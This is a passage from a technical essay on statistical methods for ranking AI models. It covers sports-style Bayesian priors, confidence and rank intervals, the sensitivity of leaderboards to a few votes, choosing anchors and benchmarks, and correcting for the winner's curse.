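Suppose the prior has a mean of 1450 and a standard deviation of 40, and the early result is 1500 with a standard error of 20. The precisions (inverse variances) are $1/1600$ and $1/400$, so the result gets four times the weight of the prior. The combined estimate is $0.2 \times 1450 + 0.8 \times 1500 = 1490$, with a standard deviation of about 18.

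The prior's weight falls as results arrive. The table assumes Elo-scale ratings, votes without ties against well-established models of about equal strength, and a rating of 1500 whenever the results are used alone.

| Votes | Standard error of results | Weight of prior | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80 | 80% | 1460 | 36 |
| 75 | 40 | 50% | 1475 | 28 |
| 300 | 20 | 20% | 1490 | 18 |
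| 1,200 | 10 | 6% | 1497 | 10 |

After 75 votes, the results have as much weight as this prior. Stating a prior's strength as a number of votes makes it easier to judge. Someone who would trust 75 real votes more than the knowledge behind the prior should give the prior a larger standard deviation.

### How sports systems build preseason ratings

TeamRankings, a commercial site that rates college basketball teams, has tried three starting points. In the early 2000s every team began the season at zero, and the site told readers not to trust its ratings until late December. Later, each team began with its final rating from the previous year. Since 2011 the site has set starting ratings with a statistical model that is fitted to past seasons and also uses data on older seasons, returning players, recruits and transfers. Staff then adjust the ratings for new coaches and in some cases where they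 differ greatly from betting markets.

Most of the preseason rating's predictive power comes from last year's rating. By the site's figures, last year's rating has a correlation of 0.84 with the team's rating at the end of the new season, and the full preseason rating has a correlation of 0.90. Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings account for about 71% and 81% of the variation between teams.

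Football rating systems use similar information. ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, builds the preseason version of its Football Power Index (FPI) from four years of performance, returning starters, recruiting rankings and the coach's tenure. An experienced quarterback adds about 3.3 points per game to a team that returns an average offense. A new head coach moves the rating slightly toward the average, because the team's past results then predict its future less well. In SP+, another ESPN system, run by Bill Connelly, last year's rating and returning players together make up more than two-thirds of the projection, recruiting about a quarter, and older seasons the rest.

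The exact method seems to matter little. Ken Pomeroy, who rates basketball teams on his site KenPom, describes his method in *2016 preseason ratings* (2015) as fairly simple. It ignored transfers. The post compares how well five systems, including his, had predicted each team's conference wins in the previous season. The average errors ranged from 2.15 to 2.35 wins, with Pomeroy's in the middle at 2.26.

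### How long to keep the prior

Pomeroy initially gave his preseason ratings the weight of a little less than five games. In KenPom's *What happens to pre-season ratings when it's not pre-season anymore?* (2010), he admits choosing this figure somewhat arbitrarily, after some testing. He reduced the weight each day until it reached zero on 23 January, when teams had played 15 to 20 games. FPI's makers also reduce the weight of their preseason ratings during the season, but never to zero, because they found that these ratings still improve predictions at the end of the season.

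Readers complained that Pomeroy kept the prior in his ratings too long, so he checked the 20 teams that had most exceeded their preseason ratings by Christmas 2011 (KenPom, *Preseason ratings*, 2012). At that point the prior counted as much as two or three games, and most teams had played at least ten. If that weight was right, these teams' ratings should have been about as likely to rise afterward as to fall.

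| Teams, by results up to Christmas | Average later change with the prior | Average later change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest above preseason rating | Down 1 place | Down 23 places |
| Furthest below preseason rating | Up 10 places | Up 27 places |

Wyoming, for example, started 273rd. At Christmas it ranked 88th with the prior and would have ranked 43rd without it. It finished 98th. The disappointing teams rose by 10 places even with the prior, which suggests, as Pomeroy himself says, that he should have given the prior more weight. This is only one season, but the difference between the two columns is large.

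ESPN's college football ratings show how well a prior can predict results by itself. Over ten seasons, the team favored by the preseason Football Power Index (FPI) won 72% of games, compared with 75% for the regularly updated FPI. The comparison probably makes the preseason ratings look better than they were, because ESPN developed the system in 2013 and calculated the earlier years retroactively. Many college games are also so uneven that any sensible rating would predict the winner.

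A released AI model doesn't normally change the way a basketball team does, so the formula already reduces the prior's weight at the right rate as results come in. An analyst ranking AI systems therefore doesn't need a fading schedule like Pomeroy's.

### What is known about a new AI model

For a new AI system, the closest equivalent of last season's rating is its predecessor's rating plus a typical improvement. Suppose the predecessor is rated 1415 with a standard error of 10, and the developer's last four releases gained 20, 45, 10 and 65 points over the versions they replaced. The average gain is 35, so the prior is centered on 1450. The gains have a standard deviation of about 25. Adding the uncertainty in their average and in the predecessor's rating brings the prior's standard deviation to about 30. Four releases are little evidence of how large a jump can be, so a cautious analyst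 might raise this to 40.

Without a predecessor, the analyst can use the developer's record and the computing power that went into training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how well these predict a model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test. They fitted this equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

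$$\ln\frac{y}{1 - y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \varepsilon$$

The period term covers progress that all developers share, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains for the individual model. Ten times as much compute raises a predicted score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% across models from ten major developers. The developer accounts for 14% to 34%, depending on which models are included. Compute, developer and release period together leave 32% to 47% of the variation unexplained.

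The unexplained part is large enough to change many rankings. Among models by the same developer, after allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency does as well as one at the 10th percentile that used 41 times as much compute. In the equation, that efficiency gap is the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.5, which is also the standard error from giving 16 questions to a model that gets half of them right. So knowing the developer and the compute is about as useful for predicting an MMLU-Pro score as testing the model on 16 questions. It may be more useful for skills that nobody has tested yet.

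Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of the top models in the first and last periods of the data. Training compute differed by a factor of nearly 5,000 between those models. It differs far less between rival flagships released in the same month, so the figure doesn't mean that compute can rank them.

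The developer's record can mislead too. By the study's estimates, Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. A prior built on these figures that predicted 50% for a DeepSeek model would predict 75% for a Microsoft model with the same compute. But there is weak evidence that developers of smaller models look more efficient, so it would be risky to apply such an estimate to a much larger model. The study's compute figures are also based only on a model's size and the amount of training text, so they don't reflect how long the model reasons before answering.

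The analyst often won't have these numbers. Only 25 of the 84 models in the BenchPress matrix have a published size. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear relationship between size and prediction error in those 25, but they were testing whether large models are easier to predict, not whether they are better.

They also tested whether BenchPress needs other models from the same developer. Removing all of those models made no significant difference at the paper's strict threshold of $p < 0.01$, though one of the two error measures came close, at $p = 0.011$. Hiding the most similar models raised the errors, so once a model has a fair number of scores, it is probably better to compare it with models that score similarly than with others from the same developer. The test is less informative about a model's first day, because BenchPress had access to half of each target model's scores. A developer's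 record should help most when a model has only one or two scores.

### When the prior is wrong

Clemson's football team finished 14th in 2024, and the players who returned for 2025 had contributed 81% of its production. According to FootballScoop's *Returning production numbers dropped for 2026* (2026), the team began 2025 ranked fourth, dropped out of the rankings by 14 September and did not return.

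With AI, the more worrying mistake is to miss a sudden improvement. Suppose the new model with a prior of 1450 has a true strength of 1600, and its results match that strength. Its combined rating is only 1480 after 19 votes and 1570 after 300. A regulator who relied on these ratings could leave the most capable new model until last.

The analyst can watch for this by comparing the gap between the result and the prior with the gap that chance would normally produce:

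$$z = \frac{x - r_0}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

After 19 votes, $z$ is $150/\sqrt{40^2 + 80^2}$, or about 1.7, which is not very unusual. After 300 votes it is 3.4, which would almost never happen if the prior were right, so the analyst should then widen the prior or drop it. Another safeguard is Efron and Morris's limit on how far an estimate may be from the raw result. If the limit is 0.68 standard errors, the rating after 300 votes can't be lower than 1586.

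Priors can also be unfair to unknown developers. Suppose two new models both get a result of 1500 from 19 votes. One has a prior of 1450. The other comes from a company with no record, so its prior is 1350, the average for models from such companies. If both priors have a standard deviation of 40, the combined ratings are 1460 and 1380, so the unknown company's model is rated 80 points lower despite getting the same result.

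The small standard deviation is a bigger problem here than the low average, because the analyst knows much less about the second company. EvanMiya's *Preseason Player Projections With Bayesian Performance Rating* gives most first-year college basketball players a wider prior than experienced players, so their ratings can change faster once they play. Glicko's large starting deviation for newcomers has the same effect. With a prior standard deviation of 150, the second company's model gets a rating of 1467, slightly higher than its rival's. Its uncertainty is 71 points, compared with 36 for the rival.

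A wide prior won't help if nobody tests the model. If testers choose models by a rating that includes the prior, models from famous companies get more tests, and the others keep low ratings with no new results to correct them. Some of the testing budget should therefore go to the models with the most uncertain ratings.

### Publishing ratings with and without the prior

A prior belongs in a ranking meant for prediction, such as a buyer's shortlist for next year's work, but not in a ranking of what systems have achieved so far. A weak predecessor shouldn't count against a model's own record. ESPN uses FPI for forecasts and a separate measure, Strength of Record, to judge which teams deserve a playoff place.

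When a table might serve both purposes, the analyst should publish the ratings with and without the earlier information side by side, and give the center and standard deviation of each prior. The ratings without that information may still need a weak prior, because Bradley-Terry can't rate an unbeaten model without one, but that prior should be the same for every system. If no chain of results connects two groups of systems, the order between the groups comes entirely from the prior, and the analyst should state this in the table.

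The analyst should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the prior already includes the benchmark scores in a developer's announcement, the analyst can't also include those scores in the early results.

The analyst can test how much the prior matters by halving and doubling its standard deviation and checking which systems change rank. Suppose an established rival is rated 1485, and the new model again has a prior mean of 1450 and an early result of 1500 with a standard error of 20.

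| Standard deviation of prior | New model's rating | Ahead of the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1475 | No |
| 40 | 1490 | Yes |
| 80 | 1497 | Yes |
| No prior | 1500 | Yes |

The new model leads only if the standard deviation is above about 31. In the example with four past releases, the analyst calculated about 30 and rounded it up to 40, so the lead depends on the rounding. The two models should share a place until more results come in.

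## Stating how uncertain the order is

Sorting a list of ratings produces an order even when every gap between them is smaller than the error in the data. A ranking is more useful if it also gives the range of positions each system could hold. To work out that range, the analyst first has to find which pairs of systems the results can tell apart.

### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A solves 62 and B solves 56. Both solve 52 of the tasks and both fail 34. Of the other 14, A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 4.

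An analyst who sees only the totals has to treat the two scores as separate samples, which gives A's 6-point lead a 95% margin of about 14 points. With a record of each task, the analyst can count A's lead on that task as 1, 0 or −1. These leads have an average of 0.06, and their squares have an average of 0.14, so the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.14 - 0.06^2}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

Pairing the results halves the margin, but the interval for A's lead still runs from about −1 to 13 points.

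Both margins assume that the error follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when only 14 tasks separate the models. An exact test doesn't need this assumption. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 tasks would be a coin toss between them. Each model would have a 9% chance of winning 10 or more, so two equal models would often produce a lead at least this large (18% of the time, or $p = 0.18$).

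That doesn't mean there is an 18% chance that the models are equal. To calculate the probability that A is better, the analyst needs a prior for the share of disagreements that A would win in the long run. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, A has a 94% chance of being better after these results. But that prior treats huge differences as being as likely as small ones, which is unrealistic for two rival flagships. If the analyst expects a close contest as strongly as if they had already seen about 40 evenly split disagreements, the probability falls to about 80%.

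### Intervals for small tests

The textbook interval has zero width for a perfect score, and it can also extend past the end of the scale. On a 20-question test, it goes above 100% for any model that answers 17, 18 or 19 questions correctly. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

Many analysts instead use the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the score on thousands of random resamples of the observed answers. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the bootstrap also did badly on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20, every resample is also 20 out of 20, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

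The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval both avoid this. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval for a model that answers $S$ of $N$ questions correctly comes from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1 + S,\; 1 + N - S)$$

by cutting off 2.5% at each end. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, and the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. There is also an older exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, but Bowyer and colleagues advise against it because it is wider than it needs to be.

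### These tasks or tasks like them

An interval can describe either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the similar items the test might have contained.

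If A and B would each give the same answers on every run, A is certainly better on those 100 tasks. The $p$ of 0.18 concerns whether A would also lead on other tasks of the same kind. Repeated runs can remove uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but only more tasks can remove uncertainty about generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a regression that treats the benchmark's items as a random sample and estimates how hard each one is. They applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks and report that it measures uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression.

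It is easy to mistake one quantity for the other. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ran eleven models up to 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions. They give the probability that the observed order of two models is right as

$$\rho = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu - \mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the models' estimated scores, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the uncertainties, and $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. On one competition, the order of all eleven models settled after an average of 27 runs, and on another after 44. But the uncertainties in the formula come from repeated attempts at the same questions. After 80 runs, $\rho$ could be close to 100% and the other model could still do better on next year's competition.

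Hariri and colleagues also suggest the simpler rule of never declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap. This rule is much stricter than it looks, because if both models have the same uncertainty, their 95% intervals separate only when $\rho$ reaches 99.7%.

For generalized accuracy, the number of independent sources can matter more than the number of tasks. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that produces many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 of its problems and scored the same model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. The textbook confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the model's score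 on the whole pool only 51% of the time.

The remedy is to multiply the interval's width by

$$\sqrt{1 + (V - 1)\rho_s}$$

where $V$ is the number of tasks per source and $\rho_s$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from the source. For GSM-Symbolic, $\rho_s$ is about 0.74, so ten versions per template require an interval 2.8 times as wide. With this correction, the intervals contained the right score 93% to 98% of the time.

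Sources matter less on SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects and where $\rho_s$ is only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. A tester can estimate $\rho_s$ before running any tasks by using the public results of earlier models. Ten earlier submissions were enough for a good estimate, and three did nearly as well. Qiu studied the scores of single models. When two models are run on the same tasks, some of the shared difficulty cancels out, so a paired comparison should use $\rho_s$ estimated from the differences between their scores.

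### From pairs to ranks

A system's rank depends on the scores of all the systems, while an interval on its score describes only that system. Comparing these intervals by eye can hide a real difference. If two independent ratings each have a margin of 5 points, their difference has a margin of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7 points, yet the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10. The comparison can also make a ranking look too certain. If 20 systems have independent 95% intervals, the chance that all 20 contain the true ratings is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) therefore builds its intervals on the differences between systems, since the signs of those differences determine the ranks.

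Testing every difference separately can also produce false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the analyst tested each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. *Holm's correction* keeps the chance of even one such mistake at or below 5%. For $m$ tests, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The pairs with p-values before that one differ significantly.

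A *rank interval* is the range of positions that a system could plausibly hold given the data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, construct it by counting. If rank 1 is the best of $M$ systems, then

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number significantly better}, \qquad \text{worst rank} = M - \text{number significantly worse}$$

For each system, the allowed chance of error is 2.5% in identifying which other systems are better and 2.5% in identifying which are worse, with Holm's correction in both cases.

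Arena publishes something similar, called the *rank spread*, but computes it from the intervals on the scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limit exceeds this model's upper limit. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds this model's lower limit. Arena also gives each model a *raw rank*, its place when the models are sorted by score. It counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

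The table applies these methods to four models whose ratings have independent errors.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Arena's rank spread | Rank interval, one model at a time | Rank interval, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1510 | 1504 to 1516 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1501 | 1496 to 1506 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1499 | 1491 to 1507 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
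| D | 1484 | 1479 to 1489 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A's score interval overlaps those of B and C, so Arena's rule allows A to be third. But testing the score differences puts A first. A leads B by 9 points with a margin of error of 7.8, and it leads C by 11 with a margin of error of 10. The p-values for A being better than D, B and C are almost zero, 0.012 and 0.016. These are below Holm's limits of 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025, so all three differences are significant.

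But B's own interval also includes first place, because the smallest p-value among the tests for rivals better than B is 0.012, for A, and it would have to be below 0.0083 to rule that out. The two intervals conflict because each has its own 95% guarantee, called *marginal coverage*. That is enough for someone who decided in advance to ask about one model, but someone who picks a model after reading the whole table needs *simultaneous coverage*, at least a 95% chance that every interval in the table is right. Correcting all 12 one-sided tests together gives that guarantee, and A's interval then goes back to 1 to 3.

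Many readers only want to know which model is best. The *probability of being first* measures this directly. To estimate it, the analyst draws a random set of ratings from the distribution that describes their uncertainty, notes which system leads, and repeats this thousands of times. A system's probability of being first is the share of draws in which it leads, which is about 97% for A. If three models had ratings of 1500, 1495 and 1490, each with a standard error of 10, the top model would have only a 55% chance of being the best, compared with 30% and 15% for the others.

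A new model with few results can have a substantial chance of being better than the leader even if its rating is lower. For example, if the leader is rated 1500 with a standard error of 10 and the new model is rated 1480 with a standard error of 40, the new model has a 31% chance of being better. A regulator deciding which system to examine first may care more about that chance than about the rating.

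### Rank intervals on real leaderboards

The width of a rank interval depends on what the analyst counts as one result. Neuhof and Benjamini used 15 models' answers to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate result, each model's rank interval was a single position.

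Treating each subject's average as one result left 57 results, and many of the intervals overlapped, so three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each wording as one result gave clear ranks again, even with only 57 of the wordings. So the order would probably stay the same if someone reworded the prompts, but it could change with a new set of subjects. A buyer whose work isn't among the 57 subjects should use the intervals based on subjects.

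The clear ranks also reflected many tiny differences. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than 2 percentage points to count one model as better than another, the rank intervals overlapped even with 570,000 answers. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, the models showed little or no detectable difference.

Votes are noisier than graded answers. Avelar Menendez and colleagues computed rank intervals for ten models from a dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes, with a separate ranking for each type of prompt. They simulated the errors in all the comparisons at once, instead of using Holm's correction, and recorded the largest error in each simulation, in standard errors. They then replaced 1.96 in the intervals with the value that this largest error exceeded in only 5% of simulations. The simulation accounts for the related errors of comparisons that share a model.

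Most of the resulting intervals are wide. For mathematics prompts, Qwen-Max ranks first with a rank interval of 1 to 7. Six of the ten models could be first. For problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranks first with an interval of 1 to 8. The clearest result is for prompts that ask for something very specific, where Grok-4's interval contains only first place.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues present Grok-4's lead on specific prompts as a case where voters reliably prefer a model. But ten models and ten types of prompt make 100 intervals, and the 95% coverage applies to each interval separately, so around five could be wrong. The 95% guarantee no longer holds for an interval that a reader picks because it is the most striking of the 100, so Grok-4's lead should be checked on new votes.

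Splitting votes by type of prompt also leaves few votes for each ranking. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) presents a method that shares information between related tasks. Much like BenchPress, it assumes that a few underlying abilities explain how well each model does on each task, so votes on coding can help to estimate a model's rating in mathematics. The method also sorts models into three groups for any cutoff $K$: certainly among the top $K$, certainly not among them, and unresolved. In the four-model example, A, B and C are certainly in the top three. If the cutoff is first place, D is certainly out and the other three are unresolved.

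Li and colleagues tested their method on ten types of task and 30 leading Arena models, and report much more informative intervals than fitting Bradley-Terry to each task separately gave. The theory behind those intervals assumes every pair of models is compared reasonably often on every task. A model released last week hasn't been compared that often, so its intervals may be less trustworthy than those of established models.

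### When two votes decide first place

Rank intervals allow for random error in the votes, but a few unusual votes can also change the order. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ratings. In every case they report, removing the votes they identified therefore does change the leader, though a smaller set might sometimes have been enough.

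| Source of results | Results removed to change the leader | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

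On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry ratings because a vote shifts a rating more when its result is less expected.

This shows that the two GPT-4 models were practically tied. The percentages in the table are harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and when there are many votes, removing a small share of them this way can reverse even a solid lead. Suppose two models have been compared in $n$ decisive votes. A lead of two standard errors is about $2\sqrt{n}$ votes, so removing that many of the winner's votes erases it. That is 20% of 100 votes but only 0.9% of 50,000. In the example with 100 tasks, putting B ahead would require removing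 seven of A's ten wins, or 7% of the tasks, although A's lead isn't statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did best because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues also found that a leader is harder to displace when its lead in ratings is larger. The gap between MT-bench's top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may explain the result as much as the expert judges do.

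The method is still useful as a check. It took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and it finds the votes an analyst should read before announcing a new leader.

### How many more tasks to run

If the order is too uncertain, the analyst can estimate how many more results would settle it. The usual aim is *80% power*, an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if a gap of the chosen size exists. For two models with accuracy near 50% that take separate sets of independent tasks, the number of tasks per model is

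$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap. For a gap of 5 points, $n$ is about 1,570. For a gap of 10 points it is about 390.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number, because only the tasks on which they differ add to the uncertainty. If they differ on a share $d$ of the tasks,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

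Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 430 tasks when $d$ is 14%, as it is for A and B, and about 930 when $d$ is 30%. More are needed when tasks share sources, because each one then provides less information, and when ranking many models, because the tests must be stricter. Separating one particular pair among ten models, with a correction for all 45 pairs, takes about twice as many tasks.

Most benchmarks with expensive tasks have far fewer tasks than this. A tester who can run only 100 tasks should say in advance that the results probably won't settle the order of two systems 5 points apart.

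### Choosing opponents

In head-to-head comparisons, votes against opponents of about equal strength give the most information about the new model's own rating. Under Bradley-Terry, the information from a vote is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the new model's chance of winning. One vote against an equal opponent therefore gives nearly as much information as three votes against an opponent that the new model beats 90% of the time.

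Some benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single reference model, called an *anchor*. Another AI model usually judges which answer is better. Testers often choose the best available model as the anchor, but Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found that this works badly. They had five judges compare 22 models in every pairing on 750 prompts, for 866,250 comparisons. They then checked how well using each model as the only anchor reproduced the full ranking.

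When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, was the anchor, about 98% of model pairs came out in the same order as in the full ranking. With o3, the strongest model, as the anchor, the figure was about 91%, the lowest for any of the 22 anchors. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose to the anchor doesn't help rank them. The weakest models were also poor anchors.

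A prompt separates two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, this happened on 45% of prompts on average, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. Detecting that one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another requires 617 such prompts, even with a one-sided test, which is more lenient. With o3 as the anchor, a benchmark would need 1,372 prompts to provide that many, nearly twice as many as this one has.

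Using an anchor is a compromise that lets a tester rank many models with fewer comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using one for three models or fewer. To find out whether a new model has overtaken the current leader, the tester should compare those two directly.

### Choosing benchmarks

A tester who wants to place a new model among many others needs benchmarks that predict the rest. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, recommends choosing a set $\mathcal{A}$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

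$$F(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_j \max_{i \in \mathcal{A}} r_{ij}^+$$

For each benchmark $j$, the sum includes its correlation with the most similar benchmark in the set, or zero if that correlation is negative. At each step, the tester adds the benchmark that raises the sum the most.

Suppose two chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, two coding tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and every chemistry test has a correlation of 0.3 with every coding test. For any choice of tests, the sum adds up each of the four tests' highest correlation with a chosen test. Starting with a chemistry test gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.5$, slightly more than the 2.4 from a coding test. Adding the other chemistry test would raise the sum by only 0.1, while adding a coding test would raise it by 1.2, so the tester should run one of each.

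Smola tried this on 11 score matrices, measuring the predictions with $R^2$. The gains over a random choice were largest for very small budgets and for matrices with few missing scores. On MMLU, one chosen subject predicted the others with an $R^2$ of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for a random subject. With five subjects, the $R^2$ was 0.92 for chosen subjects and 0.89 for random ones.

On a version of the BenchPress data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with only a third of the scores filled in, no method of choosing benchmarks did significantly better than choosing at random. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. For one closely related method, the estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.76 with five benchmarks, but the actual figure was −0.09, worse than guessing each benchmark's average. This is also a reason for caution about BenchPress's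 probe sets. With such sparse data, a tester may as well choose benchmarks by their cost and by how closely they match the intended work.

To break a tie between two particular models, the tester should run tasks of the kind the ranking is for, choosing those on which earlier versions of the two models often got different results. A test that predicts everything else well may not break the tie, because two models with the same strengths may get the same score on it.

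Testers can also add results in stages. Hariri and colleagues suggest running more trials only where the intervals are still too wide, until they reach a width chosen in advance. This is safer than testing until one model is significantly ahead, because checking for significance after every batch of tasks makes it more likely that a model will appear significantly ahead by chance. The final p-value will then make the evidence look stronger than it is.

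## Correcting for lucky leaders and selective results

A rank interval shows which systems could be first, but it doesn't correct the leader's score. The top score in a noisy comparison usually overstates the leader's true performance, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Developers can inflate scores further by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one, or by leaving out benchmarks on which a model did badly.

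### Why the top score is too high

Suppose ten systems are equally good, and each score has an independent error that follows a bell curve. Any one error is below 1.5 standard errors 93.3% of the time. All ten are below it only $0.933^{10}$, or 50%, of the time. So in half of such comparisons, the top score is at least 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The average excess, in standard errors, is

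$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)^9$ is the chance that the other nine errors are all smaller. On a test of 100 questions, of which each system can answer half, the standard error is 5 points. The winner's score is then about 7.7 points too high on average, and the score in last place is 7.7 points too low.

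The excess grows slowly with the number of systems, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. It is smaller when the systems take the same test, because an easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect which one ranks first. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the excess. The excess also shrinks when one system is far better than the rest, since that system ranks first with or without luck. Real leaderboards mix closely matched systems with weaker ones, so an analyst can't just subtract 1.54 standard errors from the top score.

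### Correcting a leaderboard

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from the leaderboard's own data. Their method needs each model's result on every task:

1. Draw a random sample of $m$ tasks from the benchmark's $N$ tasks, allowing repeats. For $N = 500$ they use $m = 500^{0.9}$, which rounds down to 268.
2. Rank the models again by their scores on this sample.
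3. Take the model that now ranks first, and subtract its score on all $N$ tasks from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, which is 0.73 here, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Steps 2 and 3 reproduce the winner's curse on a small scale, with the full benchmark in place of the unknown truth. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because even two equally good models will have slightly different scores on the 500 tasks. In samples of 500, that accidental gap would count as a real difference, and the same model would win too often. Smaller samples have more noise relative to the gap, so the order depends on luck again. They also exaggerate the excess, which step 5 corrects.

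Xu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using results for 173 entries, each a model with its harness. Two entries built on Claude Opus 4.5 shared first place at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. It lowers the third-place score by only 0.6 points, so the leaders' advantage over that entry falls from 0.4 points to 0.1. In the resamples, the two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of placing first, and the third entry had a 26.4% chance.

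The method also groups entries into tiers whose rank intervals share at least one position. The leading tier has 13 entries with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

According to Xu and colleagues, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Those seven records weren't necessarily luck, because the scores they beat were also inflated. A paired comparison of each new leader with the previous one would be a better test.

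Across the study's 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds 1 point on seven. Twelve of the benchmarks have more than one model in the leading tier.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
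| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |

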